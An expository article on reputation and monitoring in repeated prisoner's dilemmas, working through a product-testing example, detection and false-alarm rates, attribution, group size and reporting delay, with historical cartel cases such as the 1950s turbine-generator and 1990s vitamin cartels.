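# Reputation and third-party observation in prisoner's dilemmas: when defection must be observable

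## The prisoner's dilemma and what it takes for defection to be seen

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), much of the current literature is about the conditions under which players would or should cooperate.

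Reputation may give players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects today may be treated worse later. This only works if somebody learns of the defection. The basic game doesn't allow for that, because the players move once, collect their payoffs and part.

### A single round

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of product. Each must test its new version before release, and can either run the full test (cooperate) or secretly cut it short (defect). A full test costs the firm that runs it 0.5, net of what it gains from a sounder product. The test is worth 1.5 to the other firm, because buyers who have a bad experience with one brand grow wary of the whole category. These numbers give the following payoffs, with firm A's listed first.

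| | B tests in full | B cuts the test short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A cuts the test short** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If firm B tests in full, firm A gets 1 by testing in full and 1.5 by cutting its tests. If B cuts, A gets −0.5 by testing in full and 0 by cutting. Cutting is better for A by 0.5 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. B is in the same position, so both firms cut their tests and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had tested in full.

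The extra 0.5 that a firm gains by defecting against a cooperator is the temptation, written g, so a lone defector gets 1 + g. The firms cannot beat mutual cooperation by taking turns cheating each other, because alternating between 1.5 and −0.5 gives each only 0.5 a round on average.

An enforceable contract could solve the dilemma, provided someone can prove in court that a firm broke its promise to test. Secret cuts to testing are therefore a problem for contracts as well as for reputation.

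### Many rounds, with every action in view

If the firms release a new version every year, a firm that cuts its test this year also has to consider next year's dealings. How much it cares about them depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next round is worth δ today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. We can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round, which hardly changes the mathematics.

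For cooperation to hold, the firms must not both know in advance which round will be the last. If they knew that the tenth release would be the final one, they would both cut the tenth test, since nothing comes after it. Cooperation in the ninth round could then earn no reward in the tenth, so they would cut the ninth test too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in practice, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of uncertain length until the final few rounds.

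Suppose, then, that the end is open and that both firms see every test as soon as it is over. Let each follow the strategy known as grim trigger: test in full until someone cuts a test, and from then on cut every test for ever. (John Nash had already described this strategy, and pointed out that it is an equilibrium of the open-ended game, in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.) A firm that goes along with the arrangement gets 1 in every round, which is worth

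1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A firm that cuts its test now gets 1 + g once and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

**δ ≥ g/(1 + g).**

With g = 0.5, the threshold for δ is one third. A firm with δ = 0.5 cooperates, because continued cooperation is worth 2 and cheating is worth 1.5. A firm with δ = 0.2 cheats, because continued cooperation is worth only 1.25 to it. Waiting a few rounds before cheating does not change the comparison, because the firm faces the same choice in every round.

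The threat is also credible. After a defection, each firm expects the other to cut every test. A firm then gets 0 if it cuts too and −0.5 if it tests, so neither firm hurts itself by carrying out the punishment.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the condition in a form that is easier to apply to other cases. The one-round gain from deviating must be no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times what the deviator loses in each later round. Here that means 0.5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1, which again gives a minimum δ of one third. The number of players does not appear in this condition, so a large group has no obvious disadvantage over a pair as long as everyone sees everything. Wolitzky adds, however, that perfect observation is a strong assumption for small groups and an extreme one for large groups.

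The threshold is sharp. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, analyze a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, where the threshold is δ = 1/2. Below that value, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. At 1/2, many others appear, including permanent cooperation. In the testing game the threshold is 1/3, and no scheme of threats would get less patient firms to cooperate.

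Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each firm expects the other to cut every test, cutting is still its best reply. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing the repeated game with AI, notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, holds that sufficiently patient players who see each other's actions can also sustain any feasible division of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, which here is 0. For example, firm A might test every year while firm B tests every second year, for average payoffs of 0.25 and 1.25. Both firms prefer this lopsided arrangement to a breakdown, so patient firms could keep it going. Observation lets players hold one another to an arrangement but does not help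 them choose a good one.

An old price-fixing case has the same structure. UNITE's *Reciprocity and collusion*, a set of lecture slides, recounts how General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers used the phases of the moon to divide up American orders for turbine generators in the 1950s. General Electric "owned" any order put out to bid in the first 17 days of the lunar month, Westinghouse had the next eight days, and Allis-Chalmers had the last three. No court would have enforced the deal, since it was a crime, and Allis-Chalmers could go a year without an order. But a firm that took an order out of turn could hardly have hidden it from the firm that expected to win. Customers and the Department of Justice didn't know the rule and took a long time to notice anything. The firms' cooperation was bad for everyone else, and it depended on the firms being able to see defection while outsiders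 could not see the scheme.

### Many rounds, with nothing in view

Now suppose that the test records are locked away for good and neither firm ever learns anything that depends on how the other tested. Firm B can still make an elaborate plan for the coming years, but the plan cannot respond to what A does. A therefore faces the one-round game again in each round, and gains 0.5 every time it cuts. The UNITE slides state the general rule that constant defection is the only best reply to any strategy that one's own moves cannot affect. Even a δ of 0.99, which gives great weight to the future, does not help, because B's future play will be the same whether A cheats or not.

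Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a bound that makes this exact and also covers everything between full sight and none. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect observation,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

*Detectability* is a statistical distance that measures how far the probabilities of the signals shift when a player deviates. If cutting a test doesn't shift them, detectability is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every δ below 1, and no equilibrium can contain a profitable deviation. But cutting gains a firm 0.5 in every round in which it would otherwise have tested, so in equilibrium firms never test. The bound holds however the signals are distributed among the players, even if they all go to a neutral mediator who advises the players what to do. A mediator can therefore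 help players use the information they have, but can't get firms to test when the signals carry no information about cutting.

If the payoffs in the table were exact sums of money, a firm that tested in full while its rival cheated would notice that it had earned −0.5 instead of the 1 it expected, and the case in which nothing is seen could never arise. The usual solution, set out in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024), is to treat the payoffs as averages. A firm's actual earnings in a given year depend on its own choice and on signals that are partly luck, so a bad year may mean that the rival cut its test or only that demand was weak. For nothing to be seen, even the firm's accounts must show no trace of the rival's conduct while there is still time to react. This condition is demanding, but a hidden flaw that causes damage only years later comes close to meeting it.

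### What there is to see

Most situations lie between these extremes, and game theorists sort them by who receives what information. Each round produces signals whose probabilities depend on the players' actions. The rule that links actions to signals is called the monitoring structure. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), it determines how difficult a repeated game is.

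Under **perfect monitoring** everyone sees every action. Both firms can open each other's test records on the day the test ends.

Under **public monitoring**, everyone sees the same signal, which is imperfect evidence of what the players did. Both firms might read a monthly count of product failures for the whole category, which tends to rise when someone has cut a test but sometimes rises when no one has. Wolitzky's example in the 2024 lectures is a market in which firms choose how much to produce and then observe a single price, which depends on total output and random swings in demand.

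Under **private monitoring**, each player sees a signal that the others do not. For example, each firm may know only its own sales, and a drop may be due to a rival's secret discount or to chance. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives secret price-cutting and trade in goods of uncertain quality as applications, and attributes the difficulty of this case to the players' lack of common information. If firm A has a bad month and suspects B, A does not know whether B also had a bad month or whether B expects a punishment to begin, and B knows equally little about A. Starting a punishment that B does not understand may only set off a second one. How much this matters depends on how equilibrium is defined. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors, so players need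 not know exactly how patient everyone is. If the players' private signals are also independent conditional on their actions, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round.

Saying that a defection "came out" can mean that people learned of the action, its outcome, or who was responsible. A record showing that a ten-day test stopped after three days is evidence of the action. A product that breaks in a customer's hands is an outcome, which only loosely indicates the action, since a firm can cut a test short and be lucky or test in full and miss a fault. People can also know that somebody cut a test short without knowing who. In a game from Wolitzky's lectures, two partners each choose whether to work or shirk, and both then see one joint result, good or bad. A bad result reflects equally badly on both partners, so any punishment based on it has to fall on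 both.

Whether the cheat can be identified also depends on who is observing. If the number of shortened tests could be worked out exactly from the category's failure count, an honest firm could identify the cheat by elimination because it knows what it did itself, but a customer with the same figures could not.

### Retaliation and reputation

When two firms play grim trigger, the firm that suffers a defection is the one that retaliates. This requires little information, because only the victim needs to find out. But the victim must also have further dealings with the offender and something to withhold.

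When reputation deters defection, third parties ultimately deliver the punishment, as Wolitzky observes in the 2022 survey. A buyer on eBay may never meet the seller again, so threatening never to return does little to deter cheating. But the buyer can leave a bad rating, after which other buyers may stay away. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows more generally that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct.

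With perfect observation, cooperation is no harder to sustain when bystanders, rather than victims, respond to defection. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on gossip among AI agents, models strangers who take turns being able to help someone, at a cost c to themselves and a benefit b to the other. If everyone sees every choice and one refusal ends all help for good, helping is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least c/b. In the example, a full test costs 0.5 and benefits the other firm by 1.5, so the threshold is again one third. Without perfect observation, bystanders need more information than victims because they did not experience the defection themselves. They need to hear about it from a source they have reason to believe, and the report must correctly identify the defector.

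The figure of one third therefore assumes that everyone who matters learns of every defection immediately, and that nobody cooperates with the defector again. If a defector loses only 0.5 in each later round instead of 1, the threshold rises from one third to one half, and if nobody reacts, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. The other assumptions raise similar questions. How reliably must defection be detected, when signals can miss a cheat or wrongly implicate an honest firm? How soon must it become known, if the cheat keeps profiting in the meantime? Who has to see it, and why should anyone else believe them? What must those who learn of it be willing to do about it?

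## How reliably defection must be detected and attributed

In practice a firm may see only some of its rival's test records, or only a count of product failures, which can rise through bad luck. Some cut tests then go unnoticed, and some honest firms come under suspicion. Patience can make up for missed defections but not always for false alarms. How much damage false alarms do depends on whether the signal identifies the firm that cheated.

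### Missed defections

Suppose that a cut test produces a bad signal with probability p, that a full test never does, and that both firms see the signal before the next round begins. They play grim trigger as before, but now the first bad signal is what ends cooperation. A firm that cuts one test gains g. With probability p it loses all future cooperation, which was worth 1 in every later round, or δ/(1 − δ) in total. With probability 1 − p nothing happens. Testing in full is therefore at least as good when g ≤ p × δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

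**δ ≥ g/(g + p).**

With g = 0.5, the threshold for δ is 0.33 at p = 1, 0.83 at p = 0.1 and 0.98 at p = 0.01. If we read δ as the probability of another round, the firms must expect the game to last at least 1.5, 6 and 51 rounds respectively. For firms that release one version a year, 51 rounds would take about half a century. The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to cut every test until somebody catches it.

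When defection is rarely detected, the two firms cannot compensate with a punishment harsher than grim trigger, as a legislator could by raising a fine. The most either firm can do to the other is withdraw all its future cooperation, which it already does under grim trigger.

### False alarms

Now let a bad signal also appear with probability q when both firms tested in full, and let p be its probability when one of them cut. Cooperation no longer lasts for ever even if nobody cheats. Its value V is 1 today plus, with probability 1 − q, the same value again from the next round on:

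V = 1 + δ(1 − q)V, so V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Cutting a test raises the probability of a breakdown from q to p, which costs the firm δ(p − q)V. Cooperation holds if this is at least as large as the temptation:

**g ≤ δ(p − q)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).**

When p = q, the right-hand side is zero, so no amount of patience helps. A test report gives this kind of signal if it reads the same whether the test ran for ten days or three.

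When p is only slightly larger than q, patience helps up to a point. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side rises towards p/q − 1 and never gets there, so even very patient firms need

**p/q ≥ 1 + g.**

In the example, a bad signal must be at least 1.5 times as likely after a cut test as after two full ones. This minimum exists because false alarms reduce what a firm stands to lose. At q = 0.05, a false alarm ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average, so V cannot exceed 20 however much the firm cares about the distant future.

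Grim trigger is also wasteful here. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, firms with a δ of 0.99 would average only 0.17 per round, since they spend most of the game in a breakdown that no defection caused. *Lectures 5—6* (Wolitzky, 2024), on public monitoring, describes a milder version called tolerant grim trigger, in which a public lottery after a bad signal decides whether the firms stop cooperating. They can set the odds so that the threat is just large enough to deter defection.

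To see how large that is, let X be the expected loss to each firm from a bad signal. Cutting a test makes a bad signal more likely by p − q, so deterrence requires (p − q)X ≥ g, and the smallest loss that works is X = g/(p − q), or 1.11 in the example. Honest firms bear this loss too, with probability q in every round. Their average payoff is therefore 1 − qg/(p − q), which is the same as

**1 − g/(p/q − 1).**

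With p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 this comes to 0.944. Wolitzky shows that no equilibrium does better if both firms must make the same choice after every history, so that any punishment falls on both. The result doesn't depend on the discount factor, because more patient firms can use a lottery with a lower chance of breakdown (13% at δ = 0.9 and about 1.2% at δ = 0.99) but lose correspondingly more from a permanent breakdown.

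A temporary breakdown in cooperation can replace the lottery. At δ = 0.9, cutting tests for two rounds after each bad signal is enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff is then about 0.92.

The two formulas give the following values for g = 0.5.

| p | q | Lowest δ that works | Best average payoff under joint punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.944 |
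| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.944 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | none | 0 |

An inspection that catches one cut test in a hundred can work as well for patient firms as one that catches half of them, provided that it produces few enough false accusations. The ratio of the detection rate p to the false accusation rate q determines how much of the gain from cooperation survives, while the difference p − q mainly determines how patient the firms have to be.

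Under a given punishment rule, more patience can undermine cooperation. In *Repeated Games II*, Levin (2006) works through a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 1, in which both players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Suppose a good signal has probability 0.95 when both cooperate, 0.5 when one does and 0.1 when neither does. Levin's conditions then hold only for discount factors between about 0.77 and 0.80. Less patient players would defect when they are supposed to cooperate. More patient players would cooperate during the punishment instead of carrying it out, accepting a loss to get a good signal sooner and so restore cooperation.

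### Price wars that nobody started

The best-known application of this logic is to cartels. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to collusion where new firms cannot enter. Green and Porter modeled this idea as a repeated game in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Several firms sell an identical product. Each privately chooses how much to produce, and all see only the market price. Because demand also shifts at random, a low price may mean that a firm produced more than its share or only that demand fell.

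The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing one more unit equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

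In this equilibrium, price wars recur even though no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out how much the others find it profitable to produce, so it attributes a low price to weak demand rather than cheating. The firms still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise a firm could overproduce without risk, and some firm would. During the war, no firm gains by restricting its output while its rivals compete.

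In the testing game's terms, q is the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies, and p is that chance when one firm overproduces. The cartel has some control over both. Levin notes that a lower trigger price makes price wars rarer but cheating more attractive, and that longer wars deter cheating better but waste more. Green and Porter note that a cartel that chooses its trigger and the length of its wars well will usually also produce somewhat more than a monopolist would, because the higher output reduces the temptation to cheat and a smaller threat is then enough to deter it. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that some of the best symmetric schemes need only two output levels and a division of prices into two sets.

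Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In their illustration with weekly prices, a complying cartel has a 2.5% chance each week of setting off a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's own estimates for the railways. In this model the wars hold the cartel together. That matters for competition policy because economists had often read repeated price wars as evidence that a cartel kept falling apart and that the authorities could leave it alone.

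The electrical manufacturers who divided up orders by the phases of the moon did not need price wars. When everyone would notice a defection at once, the threat of punishment is enough to deter it, and nobody has to carry it out. Green and Porter also assume that the members of a price-watching cartel cannot punish a suspected firm separately, because they all sell the same product in one market.

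### Telling which player defected

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that noise alone does not make this kind of waste unavoidable. Sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation if the shared signal meets two requirements, which Levin states in statistical terms. A change in any one player's action must change the probabilities of the signals, and it must change them differently depending on which player acted.

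We can check both requirements with a matrix of probabilities that has one row for each thing that might have happened. Suppose first that the firms see only whether the category as a whole had an unusual number of product failures.

| | Few failures | Many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both test in full | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Only A cuts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only B cuts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cheating by either firm is detectable because the second and third rows differ from the first. But those two rows are identical, so no amount of data would show which firm cheated. Now suppose the failures can be traced to a brand.

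| | No failure | A's product fails | B's product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test in full | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only A cuts | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Only B cuts | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Here no row is a weighted sum of the other two, so the matrix has rank 3, whereas the first matrix has rank 2. The formal condition, *pairwise full rank*, applies to a matrix with one row for each action of player i and one row for each action of player j, with everyone else's actions held fixed. As Wolitzky defines it in the 2022 survey, the rank must equal the total number of those actions minus one. Two firms with two actions each give four rows, but the row in which both test in full appears twice, so the rank can be at most 3.

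The matrix for a signal with only two values cannot have rank 3, even if A's cheating is more likely to cause failures than B's. More detail helps only if it depends on which firm cheated. Sorting failures into minor and serious ones would add a column to the first matrix, but the last two rows would stay equal if a cut test led to the same mix of failures whichever firm cut it.

Attribution lets the firms replace a joint breakdown with a transfer. In Wolitzky's lectures, a player whose own signal is bad pays the other player. With the numbers in the second matrix, a firm whose product fails would pay its rival g/(p − q) = 0.5/0.45, or 1.11. Cutting a test raises the chance of having to pay by 0.45, which costs the firm 0.5 on average and cancels the temptation. A slightly larger payment would make the firm strictly prefer to test. Honest firms sometimes pay too, but each pays and receives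 0.056 per round on average, so both keep an average payoff of 1. If a firm refuses to pay, both cut every test from then on, and this threat is enough to make a firm pay when δ is at least 0.53.

The sum of 1.11 is the same as X in the joint punishment case, where neither firm received what the other lost.

Transfers don't work if they depend on the failure count for the whole category. If A had to pay B whenever the count was high, A would have a reason to test, but cutting its own test would save B 0.5 and make a payment from A more likely. Punishing both firms instead brings them back to 0.944.

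Firms that cannot pay each other money can settle in kind. For example, A might have to test in full for a year while B is free not to. A one-sided round yields a total of 1 instead of 2, but the average loss from settling in kind shrinks towards zero as the firms become more patient. Under joint punishment, it stays at 0.056 however patient they are. Levin explains that settling in kind always loses something, because to average exactly 1 each without side payments, both firms would have to test in every round regardless of the signals, and then nothing would deter them from cheating.

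Attribution also makes weak evidence usable. Suppose that a firm's product fails 5% of the time after a full test and 6% of the time after a cut test. The ratio p/q is then 1.2, below the 1.5 that joint punishment needs to sustain any cooperation. With a separate signal for each firm, a payment of 50 after each failure would deter cheating, and firms with a δ of 0.98 or more would pay it if they had the money. Wolitzky notes that the 1994 theorem places no lower limit on how informative the signals must be. However, players need more patience when the signals are less informative.

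An outside body can sometimes supply the missing attribution. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies firms that have promised to tell one another about breaches of their computer systems. In the simplest version of the model, each disclosure gives every other firm a benefit G and costs the disclosing firm L in staff time, lost customers and lost market value. When (N − 1)G exceeds L, all N firms are better off if everyone discloses than if no one does, yet each firm does better by keeping quiet. Firms cannot verify whether a rival's report is complete, but a rating system can assess the reports imperfectly and publish the results. Naghizadeh and Liu show that the theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin applies with a simple system of this kind. Without a common rating, each firm has only its own impression of the others,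 so the firms must find a way to share their beliefs.

### Large groups and a single signal

Two firms can at least tell from one public number that somebody cheated. Whether a thousand firms can do so depends on how noisy the number is. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a noiseless case, in which an alarm goes off if any player defects and otherwise stays silent. Every player knows that defecting will set it off, so this one yes-or-no signal can support cooperation in a group of any size.

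If each of 100 players has an independent 5% chance of defecting by accident, at least one will do so in more than 99% of rounds. An alarm triggered by any defection will therefore go off in almost every round, and a deliberate defection will barely make it more likely to.

A better alarm would count apparent defections and go off only when the count passed a threshold. Even with the best threshold, the chance that one player's action determines whether the alarm goes off is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. That chance is about 18% with 100 players and 1.8% with 10,000.

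Sugaya and Wolitzky study what happens when group size, patience and information all vary together. Let N be the number of players and K the number of bits in the public signal, so a yes-or-no alarm has K = 1 and a signal with 1,024 possible values has K = 10. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without bound, the average player in any equilibrium behaves almost as if there were no future.

The 2026 version of the result replaces K with the signal's *channel capacity* C, a measure from information theory that is never larger than K. It gives the most that the signal could reduce an observer's uncertainty about how each player's conduct turned out. The result then takes the form of a bound:

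average gain from deviating ≤ constant × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ).

The constant depends on the range of payoffs and the amount of noise. In the testing game, each firm that tests in full gives up a gain of 0.5, so if the bound is 0.01, firms can test in full at most 2% of the time.

This is the bound from *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games* with detectability replaced, in effect, by C/N, the information available per player. The information is divided among the players because their accidents are independent. A signal that carries one bit about 100 unrelated outcomes carries at most a hundredth of a bit about the average one. As with the earlier bound, it doesn't matter who receives the signal.

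How severe the limit is depends on what people observe. A market price, the level of pollution in a shared lake and the output of a team are single figures that carry no more information as the group grows. With such a signal, the number of rounds that players must care about, 1/(1 − δ), has to rise at least in proportion to the group's size, N. Online marketplaces avoid this problem because each seller has a separate rating, so the total information grows with the number of sellers and size by itself is not an obstacle.

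Random inspection uses scarce information nearly as well as possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that revealing each player's conduct to everyone with probability C/N can support cooperation under almost the same conditions as their bound requires, with a gap that grows only with the logarithm of N. If an inspector examines one of 100 firms in each round and never makes a mistake, and the other firms shut out only the firm caught, then p = 0.01 and the formula for missed defections gives a required δ of 0.98. With 1,000 firms and still one inspection per round, the required δ is 0.998.

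The bound is an average over all players, so it allows an important exception. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market with one seller, who is tempted to deliver poor quality, and many buyers, who have no temptation to defect. Good information about the seller is enough to support honest trade, however many buyers there are.

The results so far assume that the group can punish players separately. If it can only reward and punish everyone together, as in a price war, the requirement is much stricter. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that 1/(1 − δ) must then grow almost exponentially with N. This holds even if everyone can see the exact outcome of each player's conduct, because a joint punishment can't treat players differently based on their individual outcomes.

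Suppose that 100 firms play the testing game. Each can gain 0.5 by cheating in a round, and each would lose 1 per round if cooperation broke down. A firm's product fails with probability 0.05 after a full test and 0.5 after a shortened one, and the firms stop cooperating if too many products fail in the same round. When everyone is honest, five fail on average, so a cut-off near five would soon end cooperation even if nobody cheated. With a cut-off of 11, false alarms occur in 1.1% of rounds, and one cheat raises this to 1.9%. The ratio of 1.6 is just enough to deter cheating, but the firms need a δ of about 0.997.

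With 10,000 firms, 500 products fail on average. For one firm's cheating to raise the probability of an alarm by half, the cut-off must be at least about 1,030 failures. The chance of reaching that number by accident is around one in 10^100. Such an alarm cannot deter anyone, because its probability is still practically zero when a firm cheats.

David Hume drew the same contrast when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. Each neighbour knows that failing to do their part means "the abandoning of the whole project". Sugaya and Wolitzky quote the passage and point out that large groups that do cooperate rely on close monitoring and individual penalties. Their example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors each member's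 sales. Members who break its rules may have their sugar shacks searched and syrup impounded, and can face fines, lawsuits and eventually the loss of their farms.

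## How soon defection must become known

Accurate evidence of defection can arrive late, and a cheat keeps profiting in the meantime. For example, companies publish accounts once a year, and customs offices release trade figures months after the goods have shipped. When the information is certain, delay only makes cooperation harder, but very patient players can sometimes do better by receiving noisy information later, provided that nobody can change when it arrives.

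### Late news that is certain

Suppose that both firms see each other's complete test records, but L rounds late. With L = 3, firm A can cut its test in round 0 and firm B will go on testing in full through round 3, because it learns of the cut just before round 4. Having cheated once, A has no reason to stop. Its punishment starts in round 4 whatever it does in rounds 1 to 3. A defector therefore earns 1 + g for L + 1 rounds and 0 afterwards, which is worth

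(1 + g)(1 − δ^(L+1))/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good when

**δ^(L+1) ≥ g/(1 + g).**

With g = 0.5, the required δ is 0.33 at L = 0, 0.76 at L = 3 and 0.91 at L = 11. Most of the increase comes from the extra rounds of cheating. If A could cut only one test, a δ of 0.65 would deter it at L = 3.

The left-hand side of the condition is the weight a firm gives today to a payoff received when punishment begins. The condition therefore depends on the time between the act and the response, regardless of how many rounds that time contains. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.8 of this year's will test in full as long as punishment would begin within 4.9 years. If the temptation were 5 instead of 0.5, punishment would have to begin within about ten months.

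The vitamin cartels of the 1990s worked with this kind of lag. The Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other manufacturers fixed sales quotas in 16 product categories. Supply contracts were private and prices only partly visible, so managers met every three months to check each member's reported sales against government import and export statistics (Igami and Sugaya, 2021, *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*). Each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, which helped the others trace unexpected exports to a particular firm.

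Igami and Sugaya model this as perfect monitoring with a three-month delay and a discount factor of about 0.8 a year. At that rate, a three-month delay reduces the value of future profits only slightly. If market conditions stayed constant, a cartel would remain stable until the extra monthly profit from cheating reached about 17 times the monthly gain from colluding. But in the vitamin C market, Chinese producers expanded suddenly and demand grew more slowly. Igami and Sugaya estimate that the incentive to stay in the vitamin C cartel had probably turned negative by August 1995, when it collapsed. The cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene, which met on the same quarterly schedule, still had a clear incentive to continue when American prosecutors ended them in 1999.

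### When faster reporting does harm

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate (a higher δ), shorter rounds, and a shorter lag before accumulated information is reported. With perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps, but if the interest rate is already small, shorter rounds and faster reports always reduce the possibilities for cooperation.

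The testing game shows why. Suppose the firms can observe only the failure count for the whole category, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 as before. A trade association collects the signals and publishes them every T rounds. Cooperation continues unless all T signals are bad, in which case the firms hold a lottery to decide whether to end it, as in tolerant grim trigger. Let X now be each firm's expected loss from an all-bad report, valued at the start of the T-round block.

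A firm that thinks of cutting one test knows that this test will matter only if the other T − 1 signals are all bad, which happens with probability q^(T−1). In that event, cutting makes the all-bad report more likely by p − q. Deterrence therefore requires

q^(T−1) × (p − q) × X ≥ g.

Honest firms receive an all-bad report with probability q^T. With the smallest X that deters cheating, their expected loss is

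q^T × X = qg/(p − q) = 0.056.

When the association published every signal at once, the firms lost this amount in every round. Now they lose it once per block, because a single threat guards all T rounds. The average payoff of very patient firms rises to

**1 − (1/T) × qg/(p − q).**

Cutting several tests in the same block doesn't avoid the threat, because each further cut only adds to the gain from cheating but multiplies the chance of an all-bad report by ten.

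| Rounds between reports (T) | Average payoff of patient firms | Loss X needed | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.972 | 22 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 444 | 0.998 |

Waiting requires a much larger punishment. Three bad signals in a row are so rare among honest firms that the punishment for them must be very large, but the firms can threaten to destroy no more than the value of their future cooperation. At δ = 0.99, that value is a little under 100, so they can pool two rounds but not three.

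Even a signal that is useless when reports come every round can become useful with pooling. With p = 0.1, q = 0.08 and a report every third round, firms can average about a third of the full gain, but only if δ is above 0.9999.

All this depends on withholding the signals from the firms until the block ends. If a good signal were published after the first of three rounds, both firms would know that the report could no longer be all bad, and they would cut the next two tests.

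Very fast reporting can make collusion impossible. Rahman's *The Power of Communication* (2014) studies firms that cannot pay one another and whose market price moves continuously and at random. As the firms respond to the price at shorter intervals, the benefit of colluding over one interval shrinks in proportion to its length, but the cost of the necessary punishments shrinks only with the square root of the length. Cutting the interval to a quarter therefore quarters the benefit but only halves the cost, so at short enough intervals the cost exceeds the benefit. Rahman traces the problem to the firms' inability to tell who defected, which forces them to punish everyone when the price is low. Coordinating less often, or having a trade association pass messages between the firms, can make collusion possible again.

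### Where the advantage of delay disappears

When news of defection is certain, pooling doesn't help, because honest firms never suffer a false alarm. Impatient firms cannot pool, because they value the future too little for the larger punishment to deter them. Patient players also gain little from pooling when they can turn one player's punishment into another's reward.

When the firms could trace failures to a brand and pay each other, honest firms lost nothing on average, so there was no waste for delay to remove. If the firms have to settle in kind, some waste remains. In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) work out how much of it delay could remove. They compare games in which everyone sees each signal with "blind" games in which only a mediator sees it and privately tells the players what to do. Blind games are the most favorable case for delay because they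 withhold information to an extreme degree.

Suppose that the signals identify which player deviated, and that every signal is possible after every combination of actions. In a game with finitely many actions, the loss with public signals is of order √(1 − δ), so it falls about tenfold as δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. Keeping the signals secret can reduce this loss by at most a factor of order √(log(1/(1 − δ))), which rises only from 2.1 to 3.0 over the same range. Pooling makes the evidence more precise but requires larger punishments, which are harder to carry out by transferring payoffs between players, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that the 1991 partnership model lacks this kind of identification, which is why secrecy helps so much there.

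The comparison concerns very patient players. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* shows that firms can sometimes sustain higher profits by hiding their prices and sales from one another, because a firm that knows more about its rivals can find more profitable ways to cheat.

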